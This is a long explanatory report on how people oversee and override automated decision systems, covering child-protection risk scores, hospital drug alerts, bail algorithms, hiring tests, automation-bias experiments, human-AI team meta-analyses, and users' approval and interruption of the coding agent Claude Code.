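Besides the score, the workers also had the caller's account and direct access to the county's records, which still contained the history that the tool had lost. They had learned to read those records before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all of this helped, but they could not vary the conditions to find out how much. The tool did not display the data behind its score. The researchers suggest that displaying it might have exposed the fault, or persuaded workers that they didn't need to open the records themselves.

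This does not show that the workers could detect a wrong score. The fault often made a family's score too low by erasing part of its history, and a worker who read that history in the records would have wanted to investigate whatever the score was. The workers corrected many errors this way, but they may not have noticed that the scores were wrong. New staff who have always worked with the score might read the records less carefully.

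Workers still investigated 57% of the wrongly flagged reports. This may show deference to the label, but many of those reports may have merited investigation anyway, since a correct score of 17 is nearly as worrying as an 18 and the recalculated score is itself only a prediction. The 66% figure also includes the mistaken flags, so the gap in investigation rates between correctly and wrongly flagged reports was somewhat wider than nine percentage points.

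Later events give some support to the workers' judgement. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county offered services to more than half of those whose scores were too low and to 15% of the others. But no investigator visited the families whose reports the workers closed, so nobody knows how many of those decisions were wrong.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) filled this gap with hospital records, which cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families. In a randomised trial with 4,681 cases, teams of about five social workers could consult a similar score for only some families. Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The teams did not follow the score mechanically. Notes of their discussions suggest that it freed them to look at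 what had recently changed in a family.

In a February 2026 revision of their paper, Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone. They had to calculate this because the law did not allow a trial in which the algorithm decided. The finding that teams with the score did better than teams without it is firmer, because it comes from the randomised comparison.

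### Why doctors dismiss most drug warnings

Hospital software warns doctors when they order a drug that may harm the patient, as it did before the San Francisco overdose. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors overrode 46% to 96% of alerts. Reviewers who checked the overrides against patients' charts and medical guidelines judged 29% to 100% of them appropriate.

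Much of this range comes from differences between types of alert. At one hospital that Poly and colleagues include, reviewers approved 98% of the overrides of duplicate-drug alerts, 62% of the overrides of drug-interaction alerts, and only about 2% of the overrides of alerts that recommended a different drug because of a patient's kidneys. An overall override rate for that hospital would combine warnings that doctors were right to dismiss with warnings that they should nearly always have followed.

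At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, doctors overrode all 37,100 alerts that recommended changing a dose because of a patient's kidney function. EHRIntelligence, a trade publication, reports that researchers judged 12.5% of these alerts and 90.5% of the overrides appropriate. The two figures add up to more than 100% because a doctor can have a good reason to override an appropriate alert. As with the officers who rejected false nuclear warnings, the high share of appropriate overrides does not show that the doctors could tell right alerts from wrong ones.

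Suppose that 125 of every 1,000 such alerts are right, and compare three imaginary doctors.

| Doctor | Right alerts overridden | Wrong alerts overridden | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every alert correctly | 0 of 125 | 875 of 875 | 87.5% |
| Overrides seven in eight at random | 109 of 125 | 766 of 875 | 87.5% |
| Overrides everything | 125 of 125 | 875 of 875 | 100% |

The first two doctors have the same override rate, although one is perfect and the other pays no attention to the patient. In the notation used earlier for binding stops, where r is the share of alerts that are right and people override a fraction h of the right ones and c of the wrong ones,

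$$\text{override rate} = r\,h + (1-r)\,c$$

A log gives only the left-hand side. Finding r, h and c requires someone to read charts.

So many alerts are wrong partly because real problems are rare, as in the earlier example of the reviewer whose vetoes were 4% correct. *Development and retrospective evaluation of a clinical decision support system* describes a set of automatic searches for drug problems. The median search caught 100% of the real problems and raised no alert in 99.7% of the cases without one, yet 86.7% of the alerts were false. If a search with those median values ran 100,000 times and there were 46 real problems, it would find all 46 and raise about 300 false alarms. About 13% of its alerts would be right, which matches the published share. In practice, 20 of the searches produced half of the false alarms. Fixing or removing those 20 would do more to help doctors pay attention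 to alerts than reminding them to be careful.

Other hospitals could make similar repairs. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that one combination of two kinds of blood thinner accounted for half of 38,409 "very severe" alerts. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, published in August 2025, describes an alert that was meant for staff admitting patients to hospital but also appeared when outpatient doctors opened the record, and they could do nothing useful except dismiss it.

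*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers two Saudi hospitals where the software produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients. Staff overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts and recorded no reason for more than a third of the overrides. Even recorded reasons can be uninformative. One of the most common in the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed is "will monitor", but the log does not show whether the doctor did.

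Some records suggest that doctors are reading the alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, an October 2025 study, looked at warnings for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Doctors overrode 37% of the 2,361 alerts. The rate was 4% in emergency care and 57% in rheumatology, where more patients probably already take these painkillers. Doctors overrode 60% of alerts for patients who had taken them before, and only about 4% for those who had not. They also overrode fewer alerts for the patients with the slowest metabolism (30%) than for the intermediate group (39%). Random clicking would not produce these patterns, though neither pattern proves that the overrides were safe.

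The harm from wrong overrides is less certain. AHRQ PSNet's *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides* summarises a study of more than 16,000 interaction alerts, in which doctors overrode nearly 96% and reviewers judged fewer than half of the overrides appropriate. The researchers counted 5.1 adverse drug events per 100 overrides, although following the alert would not necessarily have prevented all of them. At the hospital with the blood-thinner alerts, pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. The two hospitals had similar override rates, so the difference in reviewers' findings may come partly from the standards they applied, since it is easier to disapprove of an override on paper than to phone a colleague to change a prescription.

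The form of an alert is also strongly related to whether it stops a prescription. In an August 2026 study of one hospital's prescription checks, *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, mandatory alerts intercepted 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings 54% and reminders 1%. The hospital did not assign these levels at random, so part of the difference presumably reflects how serious the problems were. Still, reminders that so rarely change a prescription mostly distract from the other alerts.

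### Bail judges against a risk score

The chart reviews depend on experts agreeing about what a doctor should have done. Bail decisions allow a different test, because judges are predicting something that later happens or doesn't. In a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, software scores the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or face a new arrest before trial, and recommends release or detention. Judges can override it for any reason. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

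Half of the outcomes needed to evaluate these overrides cannot be observed. If a judge detains a defendant whom the algorithm would have released, nobody can see whether that person would have missed a hearing.

The researchers got around this by using the way the court assigns cases, which is close to random among judges working the same kind of shift. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given risk score, so the misconduct they see comes close to the true rate for all defendants with such scores. By plotting release rates against misconduct rates across judges and extending the line to 100% release, the researchers estimated that true rate. Repeating this for different scores told them how the algorithm would have done at any release rate. They then calculated for each judge

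$$\Delta = M_{\text{judge}} - M_{\text{algorithm}}$$

where each M is the share of released defendants who missed court or faced a new arrest, and the algorithm releases the same share of defendants as the judge, starting with the lowest scores. A positive Δ means that the judge's overrides made things worse. Holding the release rate equal is essential. A lenient judge who agrees with the algorithm about who is riskier has only drawn the line in a different place, and gets a Δ of zero.

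On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than they would have by choosing at random. The 69% estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points compared with 6 for the 90% estimate. The researchers also estimated that 14.7% of defendants would have committed misconduct if the court had released everyone, compared with 15.9% of those it did release. If these figures are exact, the judges jailed people who were safer on average than those they released. But the gap is barely larger than the standard error of the 14.7% estimate, so the evidence that judges did worse than the algorithm is stronger than the evidence that they did worse than chance.

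The results were similar when the researchers counted only violent offences or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. These checks address the possibility that the judges cared more about violence than about missed hearings. The law also required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, which makes this a fairer test than most. The comparison still depends on extending a line to a release rate that few judges reached.

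About 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm. The estimates were too noisy to identify them individually, so the researchers split the judges into those who very probably did worse than the algorithm and the rest. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar on the factors it used. Years of experience and political affiliation did not predict which group a judge was in. Judges who had been police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

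The groups seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges were less likely to release people with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although neither was a particularly good predictor of misconduct. After a hearing for a defendant accused of committing a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. In a survey, the better judges attached more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and the weaker judges attached more to demographic factors such as race.

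Every judge in the study therefore had independent information, and for most of them it made their decisions worse overall. They usually decided from a written report, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. If a released defendant was arrested again, a different judge generally heard about it, so judges had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

Social workers in the trial by Grimon and Mills apparently used their extra information better than the bail judges did. The workers discussed each family in a group, but their task also left more room for human judgement. The child-protection score predicted removal from home, whereas the workers had to decide which families an investigation would help. The bail score predicted almost exactly what the judges were supposed to predict, so the judges had less to add.

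Recommendations can also change decisions without telling a judge anything new. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes research by the economist Albright on bail in Kentucky, where recommending leniency raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, even though the risk prediction stayed the same. Albright suggests that the recommendation protected judges from blame. A judge who agrees with the software may therefore have been persuaded by its prediction or may have wanted protection from blame, and the log would not show which. Judges elsewhere still override often. They followed the recommendations 70% of the time in a trial covered by *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts.

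### Managers who overruled a hiring test

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 companies that used an online test to help fill routine service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire anyone they liked. The main measure of success was how long workers stayed, because the median worker left after 99 days, several weeks of which were paid training. Introducing the test lengthened the average stay by about a quarter.

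The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one went without a job. They calculated the exception rate by dividing the number of exceptions by the most the manager could have made with the same applicants and vacancies, and the average was 22%. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, those with an exception rate one standard deviation higher made hires who stayed about 6% less time.

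The records don't include how long the rejected applicants would have stayed, but some of them got a job at the same company in a later month and could be compared directly with the people chosen first. Green applicants whom a manager had passed over stayed about 4% longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them, though this estimate is imprecise. The difference was clearer when managers had chosen a red applicant first. The greens they had passed over stayed 14% longer than the reds, and the yellows stayed 12% longer.

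The companies did not record job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where every green applicant had turned the job down. The results held when the researchers looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, where this is less likely. Managers might also have been choosing people who would leave sooner but work faster. The researchers found no sign of this among the quarter or so of workers whose hourly output was available.

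Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overruled the test because of bias or mistakes, and not only because they had information the test lacked. This finding is an average, so individual exceptions may still have been right. The managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, so, like the bail judges, they had few chances to see how their choices turned out. The researchers also caution that a manager's impressions may be more useful when the job is complex.

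### Polish clerks who almost never disagreed

In Polish job centres, by contrast, managers sometimes discouraged or banned changes to an algorithm's results. Clerks interviewed unemployed people at a computer, and the software gave each piece of data between 0 and 8 points, according to GISWatch. The total decided the person's profile, which determined what help they could get. HIIG, a German research institute, reports that 2% of people fell into the first profile, 65% into the second and 33% into the third. The question about the main obstacle to finding work sounded open-ended but had 22 fixed answers.

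Clerks very rarely changed the profile, even though they had just talked to the person and had information that 22 fixed answers could not capture. In Allegheny County, workers needed a supervisor's approval to close a report marked for mandatory investigation, and they still closed about a third of them. People with a formal right to override, and even a similar obstacle to using it, can therefore behave very differently.

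The Polish clerks' agreement is poor evidence that the profiles were accurate. The software sorted people by their "employment potential", which a clerk could hardly prove wrong, whereas anyone can check whether someone missed a court date. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, profiling also left the unemployed without a right of appeal, so offices would have learned of few of their mistakes. The outside challenge came from Poland's Commissioner for Human Rights, who took the rules to the Constitutional Tribunal, as *The Commissioner's application to the Constitutional Tribunal* records. The government withdrew the system after the tribunal ruled against it on procedural grounds.

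### What an override rate can tell a supervisor

*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) uses the documented frequency of rejections to judge whether human oversight of a welfare algorithm is nominal. This is a sensible place to start, because if thousands of decisions go through without a single change, someone should find out whether the reviewers have time to read them and what happens to those who object. But if a system is wrong once in 1,000 decisions, perfect reviewers would override only 0.1% of them, so a low rate alone doesn't show that oversight is nominal. The high rates at which people approve coding agents' actions are hard to interpret for the same reason.

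A high override rate is no more reassuring than a low one, which is why *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends also reading individual cases and checking how long reviews take. The bail judges overrode the algorithm often and mostly made things worse. Hiring managers who overrode more often did worse on average, but among the judges there was no significant link between how often they overrode and how well they did, so a supervisor can't assume that the people who override most are the worst at it.

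Differences between override rates are more useful than the rates themselves. If two reviewers receive similar cases at random and one overrides three times as often as the other, at least one of them is probably making mistakes. If nearly everyone dismisses one type of alert, the alert is the first thing to examine. A sudden change in the rate may mean the software has developed a fault or the staff are under new pressure. However, the Allegheny fault shows the limits of this monitoring, because workers there compensated for wrong scores by reading the files, and their overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%.

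If a supervisor turns the rate into a target, it will no longer provide even this information. Reviewers who must reject 5% of cases can pick the 5% that are easiest to justify rejecting, just as naviHealth's coordinators could meet their target for patient days without improving anyone's care.

To learn whether the vetoes are correct, someone has to review a sample of both the overridden and the accepted decisions, preferably without knowing what the first reviewer chose. Hospitals often review only the overrides, which reveals harmful vetoes but no missed ones. Random sampling can also fail to find missed vetoes. If 1 in 1,000 accepted decisions is wrong, a random sample of 300 will contain no errors about 74% of the time, and the supervisor may wrongly conclude that the reviewers catch everything. It helps to sample more of the decisions where an error would be serious, or where evidence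 from outside the system, such as a complaint or a hospital admission, suggests that something went wrong.

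## Controlled experiments on overriding automation

Override logs rarely record what the correct decision was. In a controlled experiment, researchers decide when the automation will be wrong, so they can count every error that participants fail to override. They can also change one condition at a time, such as training. By the 1990s, psychologists were using such experiments in simulated cockpits to measure automation bias.

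### Students with a nearly reliable aid

The best-known early test is reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). Skitka's final report to NASA gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button at each waypoint on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

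The flights contained 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | None given |
| Correct responses on the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses on all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

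Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions, although an accurate gauge or map on the same screen contradicted each one. Only one of these students followed none of the wrong instructions.

The students guessed that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when it was actually right 94% of the time, so too high an opinion of it does not explain these results. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and waypoints tended to make more errors of both kinds.

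Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) treated the results as a serious warning about cockpit design, but the students with the aid did better overall. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about six fewer on the other 12. An error on those 12 would have to matter about 1.8 times as much as an ordinary one before the aid did more harm than good. That could easily be true in an airliner, where one unannounced failure can matter more than a hundred late radio calls, so it is reasonable to read the experiment either as a warning or as evidence that the aid helped.

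### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists, who have more skill to fall back on than students in a simulator. They graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, and a supposed AI system suggested a grade for each. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

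| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the software's suggestion was right, so a hospital that tested them only on those cases would hardly notice the difference between them. When the suggestion was wrong, more experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the images wrong.

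These drops overstate the harm from wrong suggestions. The experiment compared wrong suggestions with right ones, not with no suggestion, so part of each drop is help that the radiologists lost. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a later study, had nine readers judge 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) both with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, the share that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% without AI to 23% with it. For moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. Each group made only 30 of these readings per condition, so the lack of change among very experienced readers could be chance, but the effect was smaller in more experienced groups, as in the mammography experiment.

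An automated system can also affect people who don't change their answer. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports why radiology residents revised their mammogram readings after seeing an AI's output. When they changed the grade, it was sometimes because the output drew their attention to something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. Someone who becomes more confident without looking again is less likely to veto later, and a record of grades alone would not show that change in confidence.

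### Doctors advised by a language model

Language models give doctors a whole argument rather than a number or a mark on a scan. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

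The doctors whose recommendations included planted errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those whose recommendations had none. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20), and for the leading diagnosis alone it was 18 points. Half of the cases contained an error, so if both groups did equally well on the other half, the errors lowered reasoning scores on the flawed cases by about 28 points. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

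The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice left doctors worse off than no advice. An experiment with 223 health professionals suggests that flawed advice can be worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that correct AI support greatly improved their decisions, while incorrect support made them significantly less accurate than they had been without AI.

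### Professionals overseeing a system that discriminates

The machines in those experiments made factual mistakes. The experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which the EDPS paper cited, tested whether professionals would correct an unfair system. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* that 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy were shown 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done as many sums as they could in five minutes and decided how much of a small loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose applicants who did well.

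About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a system that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a system that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not change how much people relied on the system. They followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one, but neither very closely. Even when one applicant was two grades ahead, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. This limited reliance still changed who was chosen. Professionals deciding alone favoured women, those using the fair system favoured neither sex, and those using the discriminatory system favoured men. Choices also shifted against Italians.

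The lenders' vetoes did not improve the results either. Lenders with the discriminatory system got back about 110 points per loan, almost the same as lenders with no system, and would have got back 120 if they had always followed the system's advice.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. That describes how rarely people followed the grades, but not how the discriminatory grades still changed their choices. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), EU Policy Lab's summary of the research, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. That conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment paid people for picking strong performers, not for being fair. The discriminatory system was also more accurate, at about 92% compared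 with 85%, although the researchers did not check this on a separate set of applicants. People who followed it were doing what the payments rewarded, so the experiment is at least partly about incentives.

In a University of Washington hiring experiment that also used simulated AI advice, people agreed with the AI more closely. Their choices reflected the bias in its recommendations, according to *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* in the trade publication HCAMag.

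### Which remedies helped

Telling people to check the automation is the easiest remedy, but it does little. In a second experiment, Skitka tested 144 students on the same flight task, with half of the crews made up of pairs and half of single pilots. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions had no significant effect, and neither did training that told students they must verify every instruction. A second crew member did not help either, although the co-pilots also had to solve multiplication problems, much as real colleagues have their own work to do.

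Students who spent part of a training session learning about the two kinds of automation bias error and how to avoid them followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students given ordinary training. The lesson did not reduce the number of unannounced events they missed, probably because a wrong instruction at least prompts people to look at the gauge, and they get no such prompt when an event is unannounced. The Pakistani doctors were still misled after 20 hours of training, but there was no untrained group to show how much worse they would have done without it.

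Trainees can also experience failures instead of hearing about them. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses during training later checked significantly more of the evidence before accepting the aid's advice, though most people still checked less than they should have. With so few participants, the experiment is better evidence about checking than about how many wrong diagnoses people would accept. This training requires a simulator that can be made to fail and time to practise on it, which airlines have but most offices do not.

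Another approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots that reviews this research, reports that in one-off decisions, such "cognitive forcing" reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do. But three versions of it failed to reduce bias among 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients would become violent, particularly among those who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. The machine also no longer saves any work, because the person has to do the whole task every time. That may be acceptable for a cancer diagnosis but not for thousands of routine approvals a day.

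People often treat an automated system's explanation as a further reason to agree with it, instead of checking it for flaws. Across five experiments with 731 participants that *AI Watchdog* cites, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out from scratch. A tool that points to the contract clause behind its conclusion meets this condition because the reviewer can read the clause, but a list of the factors behind a risk score usually doesn't. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could see how gender and nationality had affected each grade, yet they followed the discriminatory system as readily as the fair one.

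In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights and made some of them accountable for their performance. Being made accountable had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable, so this doesn't show that an employer can produce the same care by announcing that someone is responsible. The pilots also tended to remember seeing readings that they expected but that had not been there, which is a reason for caution about crews' memories in accident investigations.

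None of these experiments varied time pressure by itself, so they don't measure how much an extra minute improves accuracy. They do show that time alone is not enough. People also have to use it to look at something other than the machine's answer. The Pakistani doctors had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, far longer than a Patriot crew or an insurer's reviewer, and wrong advice still lowered their scores.

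### When a person and a machine beat either alone

An organisation that can choose between a person, a machine and both together needs to know more than whether the person makes errors. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments that had measured all three. For each result they calculated Hedges' g, which is roughly

$$g \approx \frac{M_{\text{together}} - \max(M_{\text{person}},\ M_{\text{machine}})}{SD}$$

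where each M is an average score and SD is the typical spread of scores. The real formula includes a correction for small samples. A positive g means that the combination beat the better of the two.

On average, the person and software together did somewhat worse than the better of the two alone (−0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), but much better than the person alone (0.64). An employer who compares staff with and without the software will therefore see a clear improvement, and may never discover that the software would have done better by itself.

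People and machines working together outperformed either alone when people were the better performers (g = 0.46), but did worse than the machine alone when the machine was better (g = −0.54). One set of experiments in the analysis illustrates this while keeping the interface, participant pool and machine accuracy the same across tasks.

| Task | Machine alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
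| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the machine. In nearly all the experiments the person made the final decision, so this meant knowing when to overrule the machine.

The arithmetic shows how hard that becomes with a good machine. Take a task with two possible answers, so that overriding a wrong one makes it right. In the earlier notation (r for the machine's share of right answers, h and c for the fractions of right and wrong ones that people override), people improve on the machine only if

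$$(1-r)\,c > r\,h \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{c}{h} > \frac{r}{1-r}$$

If a machine is right 73% of the time, people have to be at least 2.7 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one to avoid making the final decisions less accurate. That ratio rises to 9 when the machine is right 90% of the time, and to 99 when it is right 99% of the time. If the machine improves but people get no better at telling its wrong answers from its right ones, their overrides will eventually lower accuracy.

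This comparison counts every error equally, as accuracy scores in such experiments usually do, but a reviewer who lowers accuracy can still be worth having when missed errors do serious harm. The comparison is also harsh because it uses whichever of the two turned out to be better. An organisation installing new software often doesn't yet know which is better, and having a person check the software may be a sensible precaution until it does.

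Most of the machines in the 2024 analysis were older than today's language models. In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. They covered 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The 0.35 figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. The researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, so some individual results may be wrong, but such errors are unlikely to have produced the overall pattern, because it matches the earlier analysis.

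The 2024 paper found no significant effect of explanations or of dividing the work. The 2026 analysis found that human-AI combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, and that people improved more over working alone when the AI provided explanations. Neither comparison is experimental, and studies that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. The gain from explanations is measured against people working alone, who can improve simply by agreeing with a good machine, so it does not show that explanations help people catch the machine's mistakes.

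Doctors using a strong language model fit the general pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases, with no errors planted in the advice. Doctors with access to the model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

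*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested sending each question to whichever side was more confident, the people or the model. It compared more than 420 online participants with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions about general knowledge, long documents and spotting deception. The model got 68.9% right and the participants' majority answer 49.9%. Choosing between them by confidence raised the score to 69.3%.

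A larger gain was possible, because the model was wrong and the people were right on 8.9% of the questions. Someone who always knew which of the two to trust could have reached almost 78%. But the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence could not be used to tell where a person was needed.

Xu and colleagues also gave participants the model's two most likely answers, with reasons, on the questions it was least sure about. The participants' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. Most of this gain came from adopting the model's correct suggestions, not from catching its errors. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. Splitting questions into smaller parts helped with long documents but not with detecting deception, perhaps because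 that requires looking at the conversation as a whole. The participants were not specialists, and experts would presumably have caught more.

### How far the laboratory resembles work

Machines fail far more often in these experiments than workplaces would tolerate. The aid failed on 12% of the students' events, the supposed AI misgraded 30% of the main set of mammograms, and half of the recommendations given to one group of doctors contained errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the 30% error rate as one reason not to apply the mammography figures directly to practice.

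A lower error rate would greatly reduce the total harm. At the experiment's error rate of 30%, the inexperienced radiologists would get about 62% of mammograms right overall. If the suggestions were wrong only 2% of the time and the radiologists behaved the same way, they would get about 78% right. They would probably become less watchful as errors became rarer, but this could hardly lower their overall accuracy, because they already missed most of the errors. Being less watchful would matter much more for the experts, who caught nearly half of the errors. An experiment that lasts an afternoon can't show how a year of using software that is almost always right would affect that skill.

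The stakes are lower too, which could bias the results in either direction. A radiologist may look harder at an image when a patient is waiting for the result. But naviHealth's coordinators had managers who would ask why they kept disagreeing with the software, and nobody in these experiments did. People may therefore defer to software more in real jobs than in the laboratory, even when they are paying closer attention.

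Participants could override the machine with a click, without anyone's permission, and the button always worked. The experiments therefore provide evidence about attention, training and the use of information, but almost none about authority or broken controls. Accident investigations remain the better evidence on those. Many participants also saw only what the researchers put on the screen, whereas call workers in Allegheny County had their own access to the case records and made up for many wrong scores.

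Evidence from working clinics is starting to appear. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some doctors saw patients who had first used a chatbot. The researchers did hardly better than chance at telling these doctors' notes from those of doctors whose patients had not used it. They take this as strong evidence that the doctors did not simply copy the chatbot's conclusions. The result is encouraging, but similar notes could also mean that the doctors ignored the chatbot or that it told them what they would have concluded anyway. Testing whether the doctors would catch a dangerous mistake would have required planting one in a real patient's care.

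## People overseeing AI agents

Programmers were the first large group to supervise AI agents at work. A coding agent reads a project's files, edits them and runs commands on the programmer's computer, often taking ten or more of these actions for a single request. Most of the commands are harmless, but a few could delete a database. The companies that make these agents log what people approve and refuse. In 2026, researchers also planted mistakes in test projects for people to catch, which is easier to justify than planting them in a patient's care.

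### From approving to interrupting

Most of the usage figures come from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Until August 2026, it normally showed an approval prompt before running a command or changing a file. Users could answer each prompt, write rules that allowed certain commands to run without one, or turn the prompts off for a whole session.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people who had used the agent for fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all its actions in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newcomers. A turn is the stretch of work between the user's message and the agent's next stop.

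Anthropic thinks that users start by approving every step, which leaves little need to interrupt, and later let the agent run and step in when it goes wrong. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. The figures cover only people who signed up after September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February was a heavy user and may have trusted the agent more from the start.

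Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that a typical session has about four turns. If interruptions fall evenly across turns, newcomers interrupt in roughly one session in five and experienced users in nearly one in three. Many of these interruptions are not vetoes. When Anthropic had its model sort the reasons, 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or a correction, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other people interrupted because they had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Even if every interruption in the two largest groups was a veto, experienced users would have vetoed only about 4% of turns.

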